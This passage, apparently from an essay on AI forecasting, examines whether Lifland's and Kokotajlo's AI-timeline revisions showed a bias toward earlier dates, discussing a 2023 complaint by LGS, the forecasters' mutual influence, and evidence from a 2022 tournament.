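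Lifland, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt publish their forecasts and explain each change, which makes it hard for them to ignore a disappointment. Their forecasts are also not independent. Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline in February 2025 because of Lifland's argument, gave a later date that August after talking with Greenblatt, and still adjusts some of his estimates towards theirs.

When LGS made the complaint, in about March 2023, neither Lifland's list nor Kokotajlo's contained a move towards a later date, and none appears until February 2025. Both lists are rough, and Lifland, who compiled them, inferred some of Kokotajlo's early medians from probabilities Kokotajlo had given for 2040, so they may miss small changes. But someone who had followed these two forecasters up to 2023 would have seen what LGS described. That pattern alone would not have shown a bias. The 2022 tournament suggests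 that AI was beating most people's expectations in those years, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would have had more reason to shorten a timeline than to lengthen it.
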